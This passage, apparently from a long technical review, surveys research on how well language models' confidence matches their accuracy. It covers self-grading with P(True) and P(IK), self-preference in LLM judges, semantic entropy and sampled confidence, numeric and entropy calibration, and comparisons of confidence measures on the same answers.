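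One of the nine methods showed the model its other candidate answers, much as Kadavath and colleagues had done. Compared with grading a candidate alone, this raised the AUROC in only 7 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. The newer study used a different setup, grading only the candidate with the highest score, but the benefit of showing samples evidently doesn't extend to every model and prompt.

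The wording of the prompt also affects what the model grades. Kapikiran and colleagues asked whether each answer was "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", but checked the grades only against correctness. A correct but uninformative answer could deserve a "No", so some of the apparent grading errors may be reasonable responses to the prompt.

### Predicting another model's verdict

Many requests, such as a request for advice, have no answer key. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, tested whether a base model could predict how another language model would score its responses. After each response, the 4-billion-parameter base version of Qwen3 wrote scores from 0 to 9 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-5.4 then scored the same response. The researchers measured agreement as

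$$\left(1 - \frac{\text{MAE}}{9}\right)^2$$

where MAE is the mean absolute difference between the two sets of scores.

With only a few examples in its prompt, the base model's agreement with the judge was 0.63 on one dataset, equivalent to an error of about 1.8 points per score. The researchers then trained it on 160 prompts, alternating between reinforcement learning, which rewarded good responses and accurate predictions, and training the model to reproduce the judge's scores. Agreement rose to 0.73, and the error fell to about 1.3 points per score. Agreement also improved with two judges not used in training, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

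Zhang and colleagues call this agreement "calibration", but it doesn't measure how closely probabilities match how often answers are right. If the judge overrates fluent mistakes, a model gets a better result by predicting those high ratings. All three judges were language models, so they may share such biases.

The evidence that the ability existed before training is also weaker than it appears. The judge's score was among the base model's five most probable digits 77% of the time, compared with 50% for a random choice of five digits. But a model could exceed 50% without assessing individual responses, by always favouring the five scores the judge uses most.

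### Mistakes that go unnoticed during writing

P(True) is usually measured after the model has finished its answer. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) studied whether models detect mistakes as they make them. Four open models with 7 to 14.7 billion parameters solved mathematics problems step by step. After each step, they gave percentages for their confidence in that step and their confidence that everything so far was correct. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the reference solutions, identified the first error in each of 2,017 flawed solutions.

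At the step with the first error, the average confidence in the solution so far was still between 95.1% and 99.9%. When Theron compared steps at the same position in a solution, this confidence separated valid steps from invalid ones with an AUROC between 0.500 and 0.561. Across whole solutions, the step number alone had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.74, because later steps are more likely to follow an error.

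The models did respond to low confidence values when someone else supplied them. Theron cut solutions off at the first error, filled in both confidence values and let the model continue. Phi-4 reached the right final answer 2.0% of the time when the values were 95%, and 24.5% of the time when they were 10%. When the solution had been correct so far, filling in low values reduced Llama 3.1 8B's share of correct final answers from 81.8% to 68.8%.

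The percentages were stated confidences, and Theron did not test token probabilities or a separate grading prompt. The models may therefore have had some internal sign of the error that the percentages didn't reflect. Xie and colleagues asked about finished GSM8K solutions in a separate question and obtained an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.80. This suggests that separate grading works better, but they used different models and graded whole solutions, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

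### False beliefs behind both the answer and the grade

The same network produces the answer and the grade, so a false belief can affect both. A model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will tend to answer "Sydney" and then mark it as true. Showing the model five of its own samples won't help it catch the error if all five say Sydney.

A model's grades can be calibrated even if it repeats some of its answering errors when grading. Suppose a model gives 90 answers a P(True) of 0.90, and 81 of them are correct. The other nine are errors it repeats when grading. It gives another ten answers, which are guesses, a P(True) of 0.30, and three are correct. The grades are perfectly calibrated, but nine of the 16 errors have the same P(True) as most of the correct answers, so no threshold can separate those errors from those correct answers.

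The result depends on the mix of questions, as it does in the true/false tests. With 27 such beliefs instead of nine, only 75% of the answers at 0.90 would be correct. A model could therefore be well calibrated on ordinary trivia but overconfident on questions chosen because people often get them wrong.

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had models grade answers from models of other sizes and found that answers from smaller models were always easier to grade, which fits this account. A large model doesn't make all of a small model's mistakes, so it can catch some that the small model would miss. However, small models may also make more obvious errors, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to the boundary between answers it accepts and answers it rejects.

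### A preference for probable text

A model's grade may also depend on how probable the text is under that model. This is a particular concern for P(True), because the model was usually fairly likely to write the answers sampled from it. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that language models used as judges give higher ratings to text with low *perplexity*. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average token log probability, so it is low when the model assigns the text's tokens high probability. Models with similar training data assign high probability to each other's text, which would explain why using a different model as the judge doesn't always remove the bias.

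The effect on P(True) would depend on the form of the bias. Suppose a model adds 1 to the logit of "true" for everything it wrote itself. A P(True) of 0.50 becomes 0.73, and one of 0.80 becomes 0.92. The model becomes overconfident, but its AUROC is unchanged because its answers stay in the same order. If the model adds more for more probable text, a common error can score higher than a correct answer with unusual wording, and the AUROC may fall as well.

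This *self-preference* is difficult to measure because a model's own answers may be better than the alternatives. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) therefore counts a preference as illegitimate only if independent judges prefer the other model's text. The bias persisted even when the researchers told the model which summary it had written. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which also uses independent judgments as the standard, reports self-preference in both base and post-trained models. Larger models tended to show less of it.

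*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that much of the measured self-preference comes from the judge's uncertainty. The researchers replaced the judge's own incorrect response with an incorrect one from another model. If the judge chose the replacement just as often, it had probably had trouble telling the responses apart rather than favouring itself. In reproductions of four earlier studies, this uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

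Perplexity doesn't explain all of the remaining bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measures self-preference with a ratio that would be 1 if there were none. Among the outputs with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was still 1.48 on a set of programming tasks, but only 1.03 on health questions. The bias was also stronger for outputs that the judge identified as its own, so models may sometimes recognise their own text even when the prompt doesn't say who wrote it.

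In most of these experiments, a model compares responses or rates their quality, whereas P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a single answer being correct. The experiments give a reason to expect P(True) to be too high for the model's own answers, but they don't measure by how much.

### Self-knowledge or a sense of difficulty

A model's confidence can be calibrated without any self-knowledge. It may be enough for the model to estimate which questions are hard for most models, if the same questions are hard for it. Evidence of self-knowledge would come from cases where models differ, for example if a model was more confident about an obscure fact it had learned than about one that only other models had learned.

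Kadavath and colleagues studied this with a second measure, *P(IK)* (short for "I know"), the probability that the model knows the answer. The model predicts it from the question alone. For training, they sampled 30 answers to each question and used the share that were correct as the target, so 20 correct answers gave a target of 0.67. They added a small output layer for the prediction and trained it together with the rest of the network.

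On new trivia questions, P(IK) from the largest model was very well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. It transferred less reliably to other tasks. When the researchers trained it on trivia alone, its AUROC on LAMBADA was only 0.606 and its predictions were much too low. Adding LAMBADA and two other tasks to the training raised the AUROC to 0.853. On arithmetic, the ranking learned from trivia alone transferred much better than the calibration. The AUROC was 0.928, but the Brier score was 0.194, compared with 0.042 after training on all four tasks.

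P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state established a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, and rose to 78% when the researchers added an article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt. This behaviour is useful but isn't evidence of self-knowledge, because anyone who saw the article would expect the model to do better.

A more direct test used two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different training text. Model A alone answered 650 trivia questions correctly, and model B alone answered another 826. The average P(IK) on these questions was:

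| | Only A correct | Only B correct |
|---|---|---|
| A's prediction | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| B's prediction | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model gave a higher P(IK) to questions it could answer itself. A sense of difficulty shared by both models wouldn't produce this pattern, so P(IK) seems to contain some information about the particular model. However, the differences are only about 0.06, whereas perfect self-knowledge would give values near 1 for the questions a model could answer and near 0 for the others.

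The researchers also trained each model to predict the other's results. Model B predicted B's results better than Model A did, with an AUROC of 0.872 compared with 0.846. Both models reached 0.863 when predicting A's results. On average, a model's AUROC for its own results was only 0.013 higher than the other model's AUROC for those same results.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) gives stronger evidence against special self-knowledge. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to MMLU questions were correct. Qwen predicted the correctness of Llama's answers better than Llama did. Llama would therefore not meet the standard for self-knowledge proposed in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), which requires a model to predict its own state better than another model can from the same text.

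This test could miss private information that Llama has about itself, because Qwen can still be the better grader if it can answer more of the questions correctly. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment without showing the answers, so that subject knowledge would help less, and again concluded that the models had little special self-knowledge. The crossed design from 2022 addresses this problem more directly because its two models were about equally capable. There was a small effect for one model and none for the other.

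Work on predicting behaviour suggests something similar. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that the average of other models' predictions about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better (0.35) than the model's own predictions did (0.24). Averaging removes some noise, so this comparison favours the group. But each model's answers about what capable AI agents in general would do predicted its own behaviour about as well (0.28) as its answers about itself.

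## Sampling experiments on the answers a model produces

When a model answers in its own words, researchers have no fixed list of options whose probabilities they can read. The sequence probability (the product of the token probabilities) is a poor measure of confidence, because it depends on the length of the answer and on how many other ways there are to say the same thing.

### Length and wording

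Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that the probability of a sequence shrinks exponentially with its length, so comparing the probabilities of two answers partly compares their lengths. If a model gives every token of its answer a probability of 0.95, a 5-token answer has a sequence probability of 0.95⁵ = 0.77 and a 20-token answer has 0.95²⁰ = 0.36, though the longer answer may just be the shorter one written out as a full sentence.

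The usual correction is *length normalisation*, which replaces the product with the geometric mean of the token probabilities, 0.95 for both answers. Kuhn and colleagues interpret this as assuming that the expected uncertainty of an answer doesn't depend on its length. They note that length normalisation has worked well in practice but has "little theoretical justification". The assumption is doubtful for TriviaQA, where the reference answers are short and a long answer may well be less likely to match.

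Length normalisation can also hide the one token that matters, because it averages over all of them. Suppose a model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney." in seven tokens, with a probability of 0.25 for "Sydney" and 0.99 for each of the others. The product of these probabilities is 0.24, but their geometric mean is 0.81. For the single-token answer "Sydney" at 0.25, both values would be 0.25, so the extra words more than triple the normalised confidence without adding any information about Australia.

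Some researchers use the ordinary average of the token probabilities, which is 0.88 for the same sentence. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) had base models compute this average for answers written by their post-trained versions. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average had an ECE of 0.03 on TriviaQA but 0.25 on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. This isn't a pure test of production, because the base model didn't write the answers, but it shows that the average can match accuracy closely on one dataset and badly on another. That isn't surprising, because the average token probability isn't the probability that the answer is right.

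Normalisation also doesn't account for different wordings of the same answer. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The model names Paris with probability 0.9, but we only get that figure by adding the probabilities of the first two strings, not by averaging over the tokens in either one.

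### From sampled answers to semantic confidence

Semantic confidence avoids both problems by counting sampled answers by meaning. At temperature 1, a model produces each string with a frequency that matches its sequence probability, so researchers can estimate the total probability of each meaning from the counts, without using log probabilities.

Nakkiran and colleagues did it as follows:

1. They gave the model a question, preceded by five solved examples in the style of answer they wanted.
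2. They sampled 50 answers at temperature 1.
3. They reduced each answer to a short standard form and grouped the answers by meaning.
4. They took the largest group as the model's answer and its share of the samples as the semantic confidence.
5. They checked that answer against the reference answer, repeated the process for up to 10,000 questions per dataset, and compared confidence with accuracy.

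The third step is the hardest to automate. For most mathematical answers, a program could extract the final result and standardise the notation. For trivia, the researchers used another language model, Qwen3-14B, to decide whether two answers meant the same thing, so that "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" would be grouped together. The same model extracted short answers from full sentences.

An earlier measure, *semantic entropy*, uses the same samples and groups. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested it more widely. If $p(c)$ is the probability of meaning $c$, the semantic entropy is

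$$-\sum_c p(c)\ln p(c)$$

Semantic entropy is 0 when every answer means the same thing and grows as the meanings spread out. In the Paris example, the entropy is 0.94 if we count strings and 0.33 if we count meanings. Farquhar and colleagues used ten samples per question and averaged their results over 30 combinations of model and task. Semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignored meaning.

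However, an entropy isn't a probability, so it can't be compared directly with accuracy. Suppose a model gives its top answer 60% of the time on two questions. On the first, the other 40% goes to a single alternative, and the entropy is 0.67. On the second, it is split evenly among ten alternatives, and the entropy is 1.59. The semantic confidence is 0.60 on both. It doesn't reflect how the other 40% is distributed, but we can check whether answers with a confidence of 0.60 are right 60% of the time.

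### More than 650 runs

Nakkiran and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They included both base models and post-trained ones. Each model answered in up to three styles: a single word or phrase, a full sentence, or a chain of thought followed by an answer. The questions came from four datasets:

| Dataset | Content |
|---|---|
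| GSM8K | School mathematics problems |
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | Mostly competition-level mathematics problems |
| TriviaQA | Trivia |
| SimpleQA | Factual questions selected to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o |

This gave more than 650 runs. Nearly all base models were well calibrated on all four datasets when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence. Asking for a full sentence made little difference, even though it gives a model many more ways to phrase the same answer. This is good evidence that these models are calibrated at the level of meaning, as the loss argument predicted.

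Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, and the researchers found no correlation between a base model's accuracy and its calibration error when it answered directly. A weak model can be well calibrated on hard questions only if its confidence is low, so its 50 answers must be spread over many meanings.

In Kadavath and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, by contrast, calibration improved with model size, perhaps because small models had trouble with the lettered format. But the studies also used different models and definitions of confidence, so the comparison is inconclusive.

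Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, typically overconfident, and preference optimisation seemed to do more damage than imitating examples.

The researchers also tested more directly whether calibration depends on a model's ability to predict its own answers before it starts to write. They took base versions of Qwen2.5 in five sizes and trained a small add-on for each to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, which final answers the model would give. They measured how far the predictions fell short by

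$$\text{gap} = \text{log loss of the add-on} - \text{semantic entropy of the model's answers}$$

The gap is 0 if the add-on predicts the distribution perfectly. Five model sizes and three answer styles gave 15 cases. The calibration error was small where the gap was small. Both were large for chain of thought and for the 0.5-billion-parameter model when it answered in full sentences.

That last case is an exception to the finding that small base models are calibrated, but it supports the mechanism. If all that mattered was whether a base model reasoned before answering, the smallest model should have been calibrated too. Still, it is only one case, and most of the correlation seems to come from the difference between chain of thought and direct answers. The evidence would be stronger if the gap also predicted which models were better calibrated among those answering in the same style, on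 several datasets.

Some models, especially from the Qwen family, wrote out their reasoning even when the prompt asked for one word. To keep short answers separate from written-out reasoning, the researchers discarded mathematical answers to these prompts if they had more than 15 characters before the first line break, so those results describe only the answers that followed the instructions. They also measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE, which behaves roughly like ordinary ECE with bins 0.05 wide. Errors that cancel out within a confidence range that narrow could go unnoticed.

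### Why reasoning made base models underconfident

Base models were underconfident when they used chain of thought on the two mathematics datasets, even though reasoning improved their answers. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to the most common answer being almost always right but often making up only a modest share of the samples.

Suppose a problem takes five steps, and the model has a 10% chance of making a mistake at each one. It completes all five correctly with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59, so about 30 of its 50 solutions reach the right answer. The other 20 go wrong in different places and end in different numbers, with perhaps no wrong number appearing more than three or four times. The right answer is therefore by far the most common, with a semantic confidence of 0.59.

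Suppose the same thing happens on 100 such problems. The most common answer is right on nearly all of them, so accuracy is close to 1 while average confidence is 0.59. The model is underconfident by about 0.4.

In the mathematics example, the variation comes from slips within each solution, and voting removes most of it. A confidence of 0.59 usually means something else when a model answers a trivia question directly. For example, its training data may contain conflicting information about the capital of Australia. More samples wouldn't resolve that conflict, so the top answer to such questions is sometimes wrong.

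The right level of confidence also depends on how the answer is chosen. In this example, a single sampled solution is right 59% of the time, which matches the semantic confidence, but the answer that wins the vote is right more often. Someone who runs the model 50 times and takes the winning answer should therefore trust it more than someone who runs the model once, even though both sample from the same distribution.

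Reading the log probability of the final answer after one chain of thought would give a third number. If $x$ is the question, $r$ is the reasoning and $a$ is the final answer, then

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

Semantic confidence estimates the left-hand side for the most common answer. The log probability of the answer tokens after one solution gives only $P(a \mid x, r)$ for that solution. If the model ends each solution by copying the number it has just calculated, that probability may always be close to 1, even in the 41% of solutions that contain a slip. The same model would then look overconfident by about 0.4 by this measure.

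Chain of thought doesn't always lead to weak pluralities. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder problems in OpenMathInstruct-2. A model could be overconfident because it makes the same conceptual mistake in most of its solutions. A wrong answer would then win the vote by a large margin, and sampling more solutions wouldn't help.

### Chances stated in the prompt

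So far, calibration has meant that confidence matches how often answers are right. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2025) instead test whether the probabilities a model gives to words match the chances described in the prompt. In one prompt, a person reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, and the model has to complete the sentence with the marble's colour. The probability of "red" should be 99/197, or 50.2%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

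The numbers in the prompt determine the correct probability, so a single prompt is enough to show an error. The test doesn't require an answer key or a large group of similar questions. But it doesn't measure whether a model can distinguish its reliable factual answers from its unreliable ones.

Lovering and colleagues wrote roughly 165,000 problems about marbles of various colours, and smaller sets about other scenarios, such as lightning striking one of several spruces and cedars. They scored each model by the distance between its probabilities and the correct ones, so a perfect score is 0. When two options share all the probability, the distance is √2 times the error on either option, so GPT-4o scores about 0.70 on the example.

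| Strategy on the marble problems | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Put all the probability on the more common colour | 0.47 |
| Put 70% on the more common colour | 0.15 |
| The 12 post-trained models tested | 0.30 to 0.55 |

None of the models did as well as the crude rule of assigning 70% probability to the more common colour. Most of their error came from putting too much probability on one colour.

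The prompts told the models to match the numbers. If they had asked for a guess instead, favouring the more common colour would have been reasonable, since it is the best guess. The models also responded to irrelevant details, such as the order of the colours in the prompt. When purple came before white, GPT-4o-mini put nearly all its probability on purple, whatever the numbers were. When white came first, it chose the more common colour in 99 of 100 examples.

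The results are less informative about base models, which the researchers left out of the main comparison because they gave the two colours in the marble problems a combined probability of only 0.30 to 0.54, with the rest going to other continuations. Post-training made models much more likely to name one of the two colours, but it also made them favour one colour too strongly. It lowered the average entropy of their answers by 0.50 bits, a large drop given that calibrated answers would have an entropy of about 0.81 bits.

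The harm to a single user is small, because "red" is a reasonable answer. The problem appears when many people ask similar questions. Lovering and colleagues give the example of a model that always recommends the same restaurant in a city with hundreds of equally good ones.

Some newer models behave in much the same way. *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025), a follow-up from Kensho, where the earlier research took place, reports tests on 10,000 new examples per model. GPT-5.2 always chose the more common colour, and GPT-4.1 mini almost always chose the first one mentioned. The researchers could test GPT-5.2 only with its reasoning switched off, because log probabilities were otherwise unavailable. These results may not apply to models that reason, since they could calculate the correct chances before answering.

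### The entropy of long texts

Calibration can also be a property of text that doesn't answer any question. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compare the log probabilities that a model gives to its own text with those it gives to text written by people. They call a model $\hat p$ *entropy calibrated* if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat Y \sim \hat p}\left[-\log \hat p(\hat Y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim p^*}\left[-\log \hat p(Y)\right]$$

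where $\hat Y$ is text sampled from the model and $Y$ is human text from the distribution $p^*$. The left-hand side is the entropy of the model's output. The right-hand side is its log loss on human text.

For example, if a model has an entropy of 3.0 nats per token and a log loss of 2.5, its entropy is too high by 0.5, and its text will tend to be incoherent. If the entropy is too low, the text tends to be repetitive. The definition doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so a model could be entropy calibrated and write fluent falsehoods.

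The idea comes from *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019), which reports that the entropy per word rose as GPT-2 and an older kind of network generated longer texts. A calibrated model's entropy per word would have stayed constant. The likely cause is that a model always continues human text in training but continues its own text when it generates. A small mistake makes the context slightly unusual, which makes further mistakes more likely.

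A bound from the earlier work, which Cao and colleagues restate, shows how quickly this can get out of hand. If a model's distribution differs from the true one by ε (measured by KL divergence), its entropy at token $t$ can differ from its log loss by as much as

$$\varepsilon + \sqrt{\varepsilon t}$$

With ε = 0.01, this worst-case value is 0.11 at the first token and 1.01 at the hundredth.

Cao and colleagues compared the entropy of base models' own text with the models' log loss on human text. The models came from four families and had about half a billion to 70 billion parameters. They continued Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. Over the course of a text, the log loss stayed roughly constant or fell slightly, while the entropy kept rising.

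Larger models were not much better at avoiding this, at least for ordinary prose. Calibration error changed approximately as a power of model size, with an exponent of about −0.05 for articles and stories and −0.3 for programs. A model ten times as large would have about 11% less error on prose and about 50% less on programs. Cao and colleagues calculate that with an exponent of −0.10, cutting the error to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data.

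Their explanation resembles Kalai and Vempala's argument about facts that appear only once in the training text. A model learns to give some probability to rare tokens, but if it generates one that it has hardly seen before, it continues badly from there. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common item is proportional to $1/i^\alpha$, the chance of generating an item that appeared once among $m$ training tokens falls in proportion to

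$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}$$

For the prose datasets, α was close to 1, which gives an exponent near 0. For programs it was 1.5, which gives −0.33. Both values are close to the measured exponents, though the researchers acknowledge that three datasets are too few to establish the relationship firmly.

These findings don't conflict with the good semantic calibration of small base models, because errors have little room to accumulate in an answer of a few words and the two measures capture different properties. But accumulated errors could contribute to the weak pluralities in mathematics, where a chain of thought may require hundreds of tokens sampled at temperature 1. Neither group tested this.

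Developers keep long texts coherent by lowering the temperature or excluding unlikely tokens. Cao and colleagues found that lowering the temperature reduced entropy but raised the log loss on human text, which means the model covered less of the variety in what people write. Post-training had the same two effects. They also proved that a model could be calibrated without raising its log loss if it could predict how much entropy would follow each possible next token and adjust that token's probability accordingly. The procedure is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every token in the vocabulary at every position, but it is evidence that the trade-off can be avoided in principle.

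### How many samples, and at what temperature

Sampling 50 answers to each of 10,000 questions produces 500,000 answers for one model, dataset and style. A company that wanted a semantic confidence for every answer it gave customers would have to pay for dozens of answers each time. Nakkiran and colleagues say they did not try to make the measurement efficient.

Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples were often enough for a useful entropy. But a small sample biases the semantic confidence upwards, because we pick the largest group after drawing the samples. Suppose a model gives two answers with a probability of 0.50 each. In ten samples, the split will often be 6 to 4 or 7 to 3, and the larger share will average 0.62. With 50 samples, it will average 0.56. If the most frequent answer is right half the time, a perfectly calibrated model will seem overconfident by 0.12 with ten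 samples and by 0.06 with 50. The bias is much smaller when one answer clearly dominates.

Lowering the temperature makes the samples agree more often, which raises the semantic confidence. The top answer usually stays the same, so it is right about as often as before, and a model that was calibrated at temperature 1 becomes overconfident. Results from an application that uses a lower temperature therefore can't be compared directly with those of Nakkiran and colleagues.

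The best temperature for calibration may differ from the best one for detecting errors. Kuhn and colleagues found that temperature significantly affected how well semantic entropy predicted correctness. The samples need to be varied enough to reveal uncertainty, but not so varied that most of them are poor answers.

### Deciding which answers mean the same

Semantic confidence also depends on the model that groups the answers. Kuhn and colleagues treated two answers as equivalent if each implied the other in the context of the question, and used a small language model to test for this. They checked 300 answers by hand and found that the model was 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages.

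Some errors of this kind are disagreements about how much detail matters. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The exact date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in separate groups and classed the model as uncertain. If 30 of 50 answers gave the date and 20 gave the year, the semantic confidence would be 0.60 with two groups and 1 with a single group.

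Splitting the groups of answers lowers confidence but doesn't necessarily ruin calibration. If the reference answer is "1998" and the researchers apply the same strict rule to it, an answer that gives the exact date will count as wrong, so measured accuracy falls too. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues allows any grouping rule, so a badly chosen one can produce confidences that are calibrated but useless to someone who only wants to know the year.

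Some methods measure how similar two answers are instead of classifying them as the same or different. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) mentions two, Semantic Density and SIMBA UQ. Degrees of similarity avoid a sharp boundary between "1998" and "1 October 1998", but the resulting score is no longer simply the probability that the model gives an answer with a particular meaning.

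No rule for grouping answers can reveal an error that the model makes every time. Tan and colleagues note that consistency-based methods fail in such cases, and Farquhar and colleagues say that their method isn't suited to mistakes a model has learned from its training data.

### Questions with several right answers, and texts with many claims

A model may give varied answers because the question has several right ones. If researchers ask for the name of an Australian city, the model might say Sydney 40% of the time, Melbourne 35% of the time and other cities the rest of the time. Its semantic confidence is 0.40, even though every answer is right. The model looks badly underconfident if the reference lists every Australian city, and most of its correct answers count as errors if the reference lists only Sydney. The datasets in the 650 runs mostly avoid this problem because their questions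 usually have one right answer, but many questions people ask an assistant have more than one.

Longer texts are harder still, because two of them can agree on some claims and differ on others. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims. Regenerating each sentence didn't work well, because the new version might be about the person's family when the old one was about their job, so they had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and they calculated the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This gave every claim its own score but required many more calls to the model.

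Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, allow an answer to be partly correct. They express confidence as a distribution over how correct the answer might be, rather than a single probability that it is correct. To estimate this distribution, they sample further answers and measure how much each agrees with the first. They tried comparing whole answers, individual sentences, factual claims and names. They found that a stronger model wasn't always better calibrated, and that the ranking of models depended on which measure of calibration they used.

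For a long text, we also have to decide whether the confidence applies to each claim or to the whole text. Suppose a biography contains 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. A reader should be 95% confident in any one claim, but the probability that the whole biography is free of errors is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. In practice the claims are rarely independent. The model may confuse two people with the same name and get most of the claims wrong together, so the probability that all 20 are true could be much higher or lower than 0.36, depending on how likely that confusion is.

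## Studies that compare the measures on the same answers

The results so far come from different models, questions and definitions of confidence, so we can't tell from them which measure is most useful. A fairer comparison keeps the model and the questions fixed and changes only the measure. This is hard because changing the measure often changes the answer too. When asked for the capital of Australia, a model might pick the letter for Canberra from a list but write "Sydney" when it answers freely.

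### A weak score with a low calibration error

In the test of Gemma 2 2B by Alves and Vermeersch, the token log probability ranked answers much better than the confidence the model stated, but it had a higher ECE. The Brier score, split into reliability error, resolution and uncertainty, shows how both can be true:

| Measure | AUROC | ECE | Reliability error | Resolution | Brier score | Brier score after rescaling |
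|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token log probability of the answer | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.029 | 0.051 | 0.134 | 0.10 |
| Confidence stated along with the answer | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Confidence stated in a separate prompt | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| The average accuracy, for every answer | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Just under 81% of the answers were correct, so the uncertainty is about 0.156. The Brier score of the log probability is therefore 0.029 − 0.051 + 0.156 = 0.134. For the confidence stated along with the answer, the sum is 0.006 − 0.012 + 0.160 = 0.154. (The uncertainty differs slightly because the model answered again for this measure, and 80% of its new answers were correct.)

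The confidence stated with the answer took only eight values across more than 10,000 answers and clustered near the average accuracy, so it was nearly as useless as a constant confidence. The log probability was further from the actual frequencies but had about four times the resolution.

Alves and Vermeersch rescaled every score to remove most of its reliability error. The Brier score of the log probability then fell to 0.10, while that of the confidence stated with the answer stayed at 0.15. The stated confidence had the lower ECE despite being less useful, because its main weakness was low resolution, which ECE does not measure.

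The separate prompt is the closest this study comes to self-evaluation. The model read its finished answer, wrote a short reason and then wrote a probability. This probability is generated text, so it isn't P(True). The probabilities took only 13 different values, but they ranked answers better than the confidence stated along with the answer, perhaps because the model could read the whole answer first, or because it wrote a reason.

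The model wrote each reply in a fixed data format with a short answer and a detailed one. The log probability did well only when the researchers averaged it over the tokens of the short answer, as in the figures above. Averaging over the whole reply, about four-fifths of which was formatting and the detailed answer, lowered the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.64.

This ranking of measures may not hold for other models or questions. The study tested one small model, and about 98% of the questions came from SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in the supplied passage. Such answers have few alternative wordings, which probably helps the log probability. On six other question-answering datasets, the log probability had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for the separate prompt, a lead half as large. Both researchers work for Egen AI, the consulting company that funded the study, and they haven't published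 their code.

### The final answer or the whole solution

*On Calibration of Modern Language Models*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, compares token probabilities from the original generation with self-evaluation on mathematics problems. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) gives the detailed results of what appears to be the same study.

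They tested five open post-trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, on another set of word problems called SVAMP, and on a harder set, GSMHard. Each model wrote out its reasoning and then a final number. The researchers averaged the token probabilities over the final number alone and over the whole solution, and measured P(True) in a new prompt. These are some of the calibration errors:

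| Model and dataset | Accuracy | ECE, final number | ECE, whole solution | ECE, P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.824 | 0.166 | 0.053 | 0.097 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSMHard | 0.350 | 0.622 | 0.457 | 0.333 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K | 0.775 | 0.218 | 0.124 | 0.055 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) 8B, GSM8K | 0.650 | 0.304 | 0.253 | 0.315 |
| Qwen3 4B, GSM8K | 0.938 | 0.062 | 0.035 | 0.062 |

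The average over the whole solution had a lower ECE than the average over the final number in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, and a lower ECE than P(True) in 12 of them.

The probability of the final number was almost useless as a measure of confidence. Its ECE was close to the model's error rate, which is the ECE of a model that is always certain. Qwen3 4B, for example, got 6.2% of the GSM8K problems wrong and had an ECE of 0.062. We would expect this if models end their solutions by copying a number they have just calculated. P(True) was no better for Qwen3 4B.

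For models that are nearly always certain, comparing ECE amounts to comparing accuracy. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling for accuracy when comparing the calibration of different models.

In solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, no single token revealed a mistake, but small differences in token probability added up over the whole solution. Ma and colleagues plotted the running average of these probabilities and found that it tended to rise in solutions that ended correctly and to fall in those that didn't.

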